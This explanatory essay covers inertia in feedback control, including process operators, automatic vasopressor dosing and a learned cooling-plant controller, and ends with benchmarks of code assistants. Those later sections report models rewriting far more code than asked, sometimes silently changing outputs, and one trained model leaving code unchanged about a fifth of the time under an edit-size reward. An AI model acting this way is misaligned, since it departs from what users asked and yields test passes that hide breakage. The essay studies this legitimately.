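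| Drift ÷ noise (r) | Best fraction to correct | Variance with best fraction | Variance with full correction | Variance after 100 steps with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.05 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 51 |
| 8.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.1 | 811 |

If a process drifts even slightly, never adjusting it is a bad policy. The best response is to correct a small part of the error at each step when drift is small compared with the noise, and almost all of it when drift dominates.

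Noisy readings could thus also explain a dose that goes to 4, 6 and then 7. If a patient suddenly needs 8 more units of a drug, and the nurse corrects half of the apparent gap each time, her doses will follow that path on average. She has reason to take small steps because she doubts the reading, rather than the drug's effect as in Brainard's argument, so a better monitor should make her steps larger. If it doesn't, noise probably wasn't why they were small.

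### Charging for moves

The most accurate fraction may still move the controls more than an engineer wants. Box and Luceño (1995), in *Discrete Proportional‐Integral Control with Constrained Adjustment*, observe that schemes chosen only to minimise squared error can require excessive adjustment, and that a very large reduction in adjustment may add only a little error. In the drift model with r = 0.5, for example, lowering the fraction from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the variance of the adjustments by 71 per cent and raises the output variance by only 14 per cent.

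According to *A variance-constrained proportional-integral feedback controller that tunes itself*, Box and Luceño chose their settings by minimising a weighted sum of the variances of the error and the adjustments. The paper's method instead lets the engineer cap the variance of the adjustments, perhaps for safety or because the equipment can't make very fine ones. This is often easier than choosing a weight, since an engineer may know how much movement a valve can take without knowing how to weigh that movement against error.

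Model predictive control, a common method in chemical plants, puts a charge for moving into the controller's plan. At each step the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the output y for various sequences of settings u. It picks the sequence that minimises

J = Σ (y_{t+k} − y*)² + λ Σ (u_{t+k} − u_{t+k−1})²

where y* is the target. The first sum runs over the steps the controller looks ahead, and the second over the moves it plans. It then makes only the first move, takes a new reading and plans again. Engineers call λ the move suppression weight. Because the charge applies to changes and not to the setting itself, the controller still removes a lasting error in the end.

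Move suppression also protects the plant from mistakes in the model. Suppose a controller plans one step ahead using a model that predicts a rise of 1 in the output for each unit of valve opening, but the true rise is 2.5. With λ = 0, the controller corrects an error of 8 by opening the valve by 8, which raises the output by 20 and overshoots by 12. The next correction misses by 18, and the errors keep growing. With λ = 1, it opens the valve by 4 and overshoots by only 2, then misses by 0.5, so the errors die away.

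An engineer may raise λ because valves wear out or because she distrusts her model. A better model gives her a reason to lower λ again only if she raised it out of distrust.

### Dead bands

Sometimes a small adjustment is almost as burdensome as a large one, as when workers have to stop a production line to make it. *Multivariate bounded process adjustment schemes* notes that with a fixed cost per adjustment and a single variable to control, the best policy is a dead band. The operator does nothing while the process is within certain limits of the target and brings it back when it crosses a limit.

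A simplified case shows how wide the band should be. Suppose the process drifts in small random steps of variance d², the readings have no noise, each adjustment has a fixed cost C, and the operator also pays the squared distance from target at every step. With limits at −L and +L, the process takes about L²/d² steps to reach one, and its squared distance from target averages L²/6 on the way. The average cost per step is

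L²/6 + Cd²/L²

which is lowest when L = (6Cd²)^(1/4). With d² = 1 and C = 216, the operator should wait until the process is 6 units off target, which happens about every 36 steps. Making each adjustment 16 times as costly only doubles the limit to 12, but adjustments then become four times as rare.

Every adjustment under this rule is large, because the operator waits for a large error and then removes all of it. A fixed cost per change gives the operator a good reason to act rarely but little reason to act in small steps. The squared penalty in model predictive control instead favours small, frequent changes, so a designer who wants to imitate expert restraint needs to know whether the experts make few changes or small ones.

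### Do skilled operators make small changes?

Some of the best descriptions of people controlling a slow process by hand come from paper mills of the 1960s. Attwood (1969), in *The interaction between human and automatic control*, studied machinemen who controlled the paper's weight with a valve called a stuffgate. After they adjusted the valve, the weight did not change for about three minutes, then moved slowly towards its new level over much of an hour. The machinemen knew there was a delay but did not understand how it worked.

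One night the machineman had to make a scheduled reduction in weight from 22.9 to 21.3 pounds. He closed the valve considerably, then closed it further when the next reel still weighed 22.6. The following reel weighed 21.3, so he left the valve alone. The next was too light at 20.2, so he opened the valve. The one after that was too heavy at 22.1. The weight swung back and forth until about four in the morning. The valve ended up exactly where he had first put it, and Attwood concludes that leaving it there would have prevented the oscillation.

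Delay alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a dial has to go from 0 to 8, and each reading shows the effect of the setting from two steps earlier. An operator who always corrects the full visible error turns the dial to 8, sees a reading of 0 again, and turns it to 16. The next reading is 8, which is on target, but the one after it is 16, and the readings keep cycling between 0 and 16. If the operator had waited for the first change to take effect, one move of 8 would have been enough.

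Attwood built a laboratory task in which people controlled the temperature of water at the far end of a long pipe. Beginners adjusted the control far too often and by too much. A new group who could adjust it only every five minutes did considerably better by their third trial. When others could see a chart of past temperatures, many moved the control straight to the right setting and waited. These results support waiting between adjustments, but the best performers made the whole change at once.

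Later studies also find that skilled operators make fewer changes. In *Acquisition of Process Control Skills* (Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak, 1986), people controlling up to four simulated water baths made fewer control actions as they gained experience. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, says that an experienced operator changing a process to a new level makes the minimum number of actions, and the output moves there smoothly and quickly, whereas with an inexperienced operator it oscillates around the target. An operator may need abrupt actions to produce this smooth output.

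In *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, Umbers (1976) describes an experiment on an air mixer by Kragt and Landeweerd. People at first followed the temperature closely and kept overshooting. With practice, they closed the valve, waited, opened it fully, waited again and made a slight final correction. Two of the three moves were therefore about as large as the valve allowed.

Experts can also hold back because they expect a problem to resolve without intervention. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, studied people who shared out electricity among five steel furnaces, with a limit on the total for each half hour. They made only 9 or 10 control actions an hour. Measures of their control differed little between experienced operators and students, so Bainbridge asked them to think aloud. If the furnaces were using too much power, an experienced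 operator checked whether one of them was about to finish a demanding stage, which would make action unnecessary. Students at first just reacted to the excess. A policy that learned from the operators' actions without the furnace schedule might copy the inaction but not learn the conditions that justified it.

The evidence for small changes is mostly anecdotal. In the discussion printed with Attwood's paper, one participant said that inexperienced operators of a pulp digester had overcompensated, whereas experienced paper-machine crews generally undercompensated. Undercompensation fits a skilled response to noise, but it could also be excessive caution. Another participant described an operator who used to make as few valve changes as possible. After watching a computer control the valve, he made more and larger changes himself, so he evidently did not consider his earlier restraint essential.

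The effort of making a change may also restrain people. Attwood noticed that people who typed in a valve setting were more inclined to make rapid changes than people who had to turn a wheel. If the effort of turning the wheel restrained them, a machine that imitates their restraint would not save any effort by doing so.

The premise that experts make small changes is only partly right for process control. There is fairly consistent evidence that skilled operators act less often than beginners, and good evidence that beginners overreact. But when the target changes and a skilled operator knows the right setting, she often moves straight to it. Penalising the size of each change would discourage this and do little to teach a policy to wait for its last action to take effect.

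### Blood pressure under automatic control

An automatic controller that acts constantly should do worse than people if they act rarely because rare action is better, but it should do better if they act rarely because they have other things to attend to. Researchers have compared manual and automatic control of vasopressors, using closed-loop systems in which a computer reads the patient's blood pressure and adjusts the pump.

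*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with 215 patients. In the five trials that measured it, patients under automatic control spent 34 percentage points more of the time within their target blood pressure range than patients whose staff adjusted the drug by hand (uncertainty range 20 to 47 points). They also spent 18 points less of the time with low blood pressure. The total dose of norepinephrine did not clearly differ, so the controllers did not achieve this just by giving more of the drug.

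*Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock* reports an experiment in which either people or an automatic system gave fluid and norepinephrine to rats in shock. Over one hour of treatment, people made a median of 20 adjustments and the automatic system made 55. The automatic system raised blood pressure faster and kept it on target almost 75 per cent of the time. Even the manual rate of one adjustment every three minutes would be hard for a nurse with several patients to keep up for long.

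In the sixth human trial, *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* (Merouani and colleagues, 2008), a computer weaned one group of patients off norepinephrine. It changed the infusion rate by 1 to 20 per cent every seven minutes without human oversight. In the other group, doctors changed the rate at their own discretion. According to a review, *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, shock lasted a median of 28.5 hours under automatic control and 57.5 hours under the doctors.

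The trial counted shock as over when the patient came off norepinephrine. Its result therefore suggests that many patients under the doctors' care stayed on the drug longer than they needed to, as Festor and colleagues suspected of some patients in the sepsis records. It does not show that patients recovered in half the time. The hospital also had no weaning protocol for nurses, and a simple written one might have narrowed the gap.

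These results are evidence against designing a policy to make adjustments as rarely as humans do. They provide much less evidence about whether large changes are safe, because the septic-shock controller changed the dose often but in small steps. With cuts of at most 20 per cent, lowering the dose from 0.8 to 0.1 takes ten changes, or just over an hour.

The evidence on harm is also limited. In the combined trials, the risk of a major adverse event under automatic control was 0.73 times the risk under manual control, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44. Most of the trials lasted only a few hours and took place during or after surgery. It is unclear whether better control of blood pressure reduces organ damage.

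The trials also do not separate attention from skill, since the computer might choose better doses than people do. Researchers could test this by running the same algorithm twice, once free to act at any time and once limited to the number of adjustments a nurse would make. If the limited version controlled blood pressure no better than the nurses did, attention would explain most of the gap.

### A learned controller in two buildings

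The controllers in the vasopressor trials followed rules that engineers had designed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a policy learned from data. It ran the cooling plants of two real sites in an experiment by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building-management systems. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used, with no penalty for changing a setting.

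BCOOLER and the existing controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The existing controller followed hand-written rules that Trane had tuned for the experiment. After adjusting for the weather and the demand for cooling, Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It kept within the building managers' limits about as well as the existing controller.

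Besides low energy use, the managers required BCOOLER to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting readings, such as a maximum water temperature. Staff could switch it off at any time, and the plant automatically went back to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no action that satisfied them all.

Only some of these requirements concerned change. A chiller, the machine that cools the water, could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, presumably because frequent switching wears the equipment. BCOOLER's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues used a separate hand-written rule to control the switching. Other settings could change every five minutes. The operators thus asked for inertia only where a particular change was troublesome.

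BCOOLER did favour small changes when it searched for actions. It considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings at each step, and sampled most of them close to the previous ones. For instance, if the allowed changes in a temperature ran from 0.1 to 10 degrees, half of the sampled changes would be below 1 degree. This was meant to allow fine tuning without an impossibly long search, and a large change was not penalised if it scored best. BCOOLER also used ten networks to predict energy use and usually marked down actions for which their predictions differed, which discouraged unfamiliar settings but not large changes in themselves.

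Luo and colleagues report that it was difficult to get the managers' wishes into the system. A manager could easily say whether a given situation broke a rule, but could not list all the rules in advance. It was also very hard to get managers to put a number on how bad it would be to break one. This supports the view that experts protect things they have not listed. But some of the rules they did list were unnecessary. Several times, the team found that the old controller took actions that BCOOLER's limits forbade, and then worked with Trane to relax those limits.

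The old controller's steadiness also made its records poor training data. Many of its settings never changed, so the networks could not learn the effects of changing them and came to ignore the settings altogether. A policy that stayed close to those records would have learned little from them. Luo and colleagues eventually trained BCOOLER only on data from its own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

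The old controller set the water that carries heat away from the chillers to a constant temperature. One of BCOOLER's improvements was often to make this water colder, which raised the cooling towers' power use but cut the chillers' by more. The constant setting came from a coarse rule that engineers had written because the best trade-off was too complicated to work out by hand. No one had identified any harm that this inertia prevented.

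The experiment was too short to show whether BCOOLER's adjustments wore out equipment sooner, and it took place in seasons when the weather was changing between warm and cool. The savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the machines were running near capacity and left the controller fewer options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, published in March 2026, still bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these two live experiments rather than on any lasting deployment.

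## Code assistants that change more than they were asked to

Researchers can measure missing inertia unusually precisely in code assistants built on language models. A programmer can run a program's tests after each repair and count the lines that changed, so she can often prove that a smaller change would have done the same job, which an operator at a cooling plant can rarely do. Researchers can even know the smallest repair in advance if they put the fault into a working program themselves. They also have an exact baseline, the file before the edit, whereas an impact regulariser usually has to simulate one.

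### One fault, two repairs

The Python function below should add up a list of numbers, but its loop stops one item early.

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        s += xs[i]
    return s
```

For the list 1, 2, 3 it returns 3 instead of 6. Deleting "- 1" repairs it. An assistant could also replace the whole body:

```python
def total(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
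    return sum(float(x) for x in xs if x is not None)
```

Both repairs pass a test that expects 6. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, they score the same, so training does not favor the smaller one.

A programmer has reasons to prefer the one-line repair. She can check the deletion at a glance, but she has to read the whole rewrite to work out whether it still does everything the old code did. In this case it doesn't. If a payment is missing from the list, the one-line repair stops with an error, while the rewrite skips the gap and returns a total that is too low. The test doesn't catch this because nobody thought to include a missing payment. If software took over the reviewing, the effort would matter less, but hidden breakage would do just as much harm.

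Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, describe a real off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and code to handle missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Among models that passed in all five attempts at this problem, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

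### Measuring the excess

Zhu and colleagues put one or two small faults into the correct solutions of 400 Python problems, and kept only faulty versions that failed the problem's tests. Half of the programs need a change to a single token (a word, number or symbol), and no repair touches more than two lines. If C is the faulty program, G the known repair and M the model's repair, the excess is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

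Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one program into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer program. The faulty function above has 24 tokens in its body. The one-line repair deletes two of them, giving a distance of 0.08. The rewrite takes 22 changes, giving a distance of 0.92, so its excess is about 0.83.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. In 94.8 per cent of the cases where they reached a majority view, the majority found the repair with less excess easier to review. This shows that the measure of excess tracks what programmers say they prefer, though nobody timed the reviews or counted the mistakes reviewers missed.

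The table gives results for the reasoning versions of seven of the models. Each model received a plain request to fix the function, and then the same request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. The excess is an average over repairs that passed.

| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Passed, with added words | Excess, with added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
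| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 81.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

The models that edited least also tended to pass most often, so models could edit less without being less correct. But better models will not necessarily edit less. Claude Opus 4.7 had slightly more excess editing than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in this mode, and extended reasoning made some models edit less and others more.

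Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 of the most heavily over-edited repairs, and other models mostly agreed with its labels. About 64 per cent added broad checks or fallbacks, and 35 per cent changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one case, a function wrote each measurement of processor use on its own line of a file. GPT-5.5's repair saved them all as a single block instead. The tests passed, but any other program that read the file line by line would probably have failed.

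### Passing the tests with unnecessary edits

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured over-editing on 5,751 Python programs, each with one to four single-line faults. It defines precision as the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. If a model edits ten lines to fix a fault that needs one, its precision is 10 per cent. The published scores are slightly more lenient because they credit up to two extra lines per fault if the model's own solution depends on them.

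Every model was told to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex still had a precision of only 39.7 per cent, although it passed the tests on 76.1 per cent of the programs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed on 79.0 per cent, with a precision of 45.0 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often as GPT-5.1-Codex, at 75.7 per cent, but its precision was 71.8 per cent.

These programs are harder than average because Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 others that most of the models repaired perfectly. With those included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision rises to 50.3 per cent but remains the lowest of the nine models. On a smaller set with longer faults, some from real software projects, the newer GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3 per cent and a precision of 60.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar pass rate but a precision of 77.8 per cent.

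Chai and colleagues also inspected benchmark patches that failed the tests despite being partly right. In 39 per cent of them, the model had fixed every planted fault but broken something else. Breakage that the tests missed was much rarer. When the researchers submitted 216 passing patches to a programming site with a fuller set of tests, only four failed. Those four had lower precision on average, which suggests a link between low precision and missed breakage, but four cases are too few to establish one. The programs were self-contained puzzles with no other software depending on their output, so these results probably understate the risk in a working codebase.

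### Is it enough to state the preference?

Programmers can tell a model to make small changes, so it need not infer this preference from old patches. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Across the 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues tested, the instruction lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. They conclude that over-editing is easy to steer. Chai and colleagues call such instructions "necessary but insufficient". When they left the instruction out, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20 per cent.

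Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, are more pessimistic. They asked models to make real changes taken from the history of projects in the Rust programming language, starting from code that one of five models had written. A strict prompt listed what to leave unchanged, such as variable names and control flow. The prompt made the edits by Olmo3 7B, a small open model, slightly smaller on code from three of the five models and larger on code from the other two.

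The first two findings conflict less than their conclusions do. In both studies the instruction helped a good deal but left much of the problem, and in the study by Zhu and colleagues two thirds of the excess remained. The kind of fault may explain some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues mostly used simple faults such as a swapped operator, and in an early trial by Chai and colleagues, leading models reached at least 90 per cent precision on faults like that. Zhong and colleagues got their negative result from a single weak model that failed more than three quarters of the tasks under either prompt, and a model that can't find the right change is unlikely to make only that change.

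The wording of the request also affects the excess. With Qwen3-14B, the milder request cut it from 0.123 to 0.074, asking for the smallest possible patch cut it to 0.035, and a limit of three lines cut it to 0.024. When Chai and colleagues allowed up to three revisions, the models passed more tests, but their precision generally stayed the same or fell.

### Training a model to edit less

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prefer small repairs. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example repairs, its repairs passed for 93.2 per cent of programs with the kinds of fault in the examples, but for only 45.8 per cent of programs with new kinds. Its score on a general coding benchmark also fell, from 32.6 to 17.7 per cent.

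Reinforcement learning worked better. A repair that failed the tests earned −0.2, and one that passed earned

r = 0.1 − E

On new kinds of fault, the trained model passed 78.2 per cent of the time with an average excess of 0.050, and its general coding score did not fall. A reward for correctness alone produced an excess of 0.189 and a slightly lower pass rate. The two rewards differed only in whether they penalised excess, so this is direct evidence that the missing penalty matters. The preference for small changes also carried over to real faults in Java programs, where the model changed about a third fewer tokens and repaired almost as many faults as before (7.0 per cent compared with 7.4).

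### When the small repair is wrong

Some faults need a large change. Suppose a shop's software stores prices in a form that introduces tiny rounding errors, and one invoice is wrong by a penny. A programmer can round that total in one line or change the whole program to count in whole pennies. A penalty on edit size would favour the one-line patch, which passes the test for that invoice but leaves the same fault everywhere else.

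Neither benchmark includes such cases, because Chai and colleagues left out faults that require a change of design and Zhu and colleagues restricted their study to local repairs. Both benchmarks were therefore built so that a small edit was the right answer. Even then, some extra editing was useful or harmless. When Zhu and colleagues had someone check 100 working repairs with high excess, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and a few of the imprecise patches that Chai and colleagues inspected had corrected real faults in the reference solution.

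Zhu and colleagues' reward allows for large repairs in principle, because it subtracts the size of the known repair. But the known repairs in training were all collections of small fixes, and in ordinary use nobody knows the right size beforehand. The penalty is also so severe that any working repair with an excess above 0.3 gets a lower reward than a failed one. The rewrite of the adding function would get −0.73, compared with −0.2 for a wrong answer.

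Zhong and colleagues avoid that particular problem by multiplying a score for correctness by a score for smallness:

R = R_exec / (1 + 0.33 · D_m / D_h)

D_m is the size of the model's edit, and D_h is the size of the human developer's. R_exec gives 0.2 for code that compiles, up to 0.4 for passing the tests the old code passed, and up to 0.4 for passing new ones. A complete edit scores 0.75 if it is as large as the developer's and about 0.6 if it is twice as large. Returning the old code unchanged also scores about 0.6 if that code still compiles, so the model then scores higher by changing nothing than by making a complete edit more than about twice as large as the developer's.

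The trained model's behaviour fits this calculation. Its edits were less than half as large as before, and it passed more tests on code from every source except itself. But it returned the code unchanged in 19.94 per cent of cases, and it often failed to apply a new name everywhere it was needed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it leaves code alone when it cannot make the requested change. Whatever the cause, failing to make a change the user asked for resembles therapeutic inertia.

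### What AI companies have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how their models should behave, which cover far more than code. OpenAI revised its account, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A request to fix a bug seldom mentions the rest of the file, but the user usually wants it left alone.

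An earlier page, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, comes closer to a rule about limited action. It expects agents to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the versions and judges the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Choosing between a patch and a redesign is often such a case.

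In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic hopes for a model with the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well in any circumstances. The first aim Anthropic lists in a summary is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how severe a possible harm is and whether it is reversible.

The difficulty of undoing changes is a weak argument against over-editing, because programmers keep old versions of their files and can usually restore one in seconds. The argument is stronger once the new code is running, since a changed output format can spoil months of records before anyone notices. In both situations the assistant should do what the person wanted, but that principle doesn't settle how many extra lines a sturdier function is worth. A three-line limit would settle it, but would also rule out the redesign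 of the shop's software. An assistant could instead make the small repair, explain why a larger one may be needed, and let the programmer decide.
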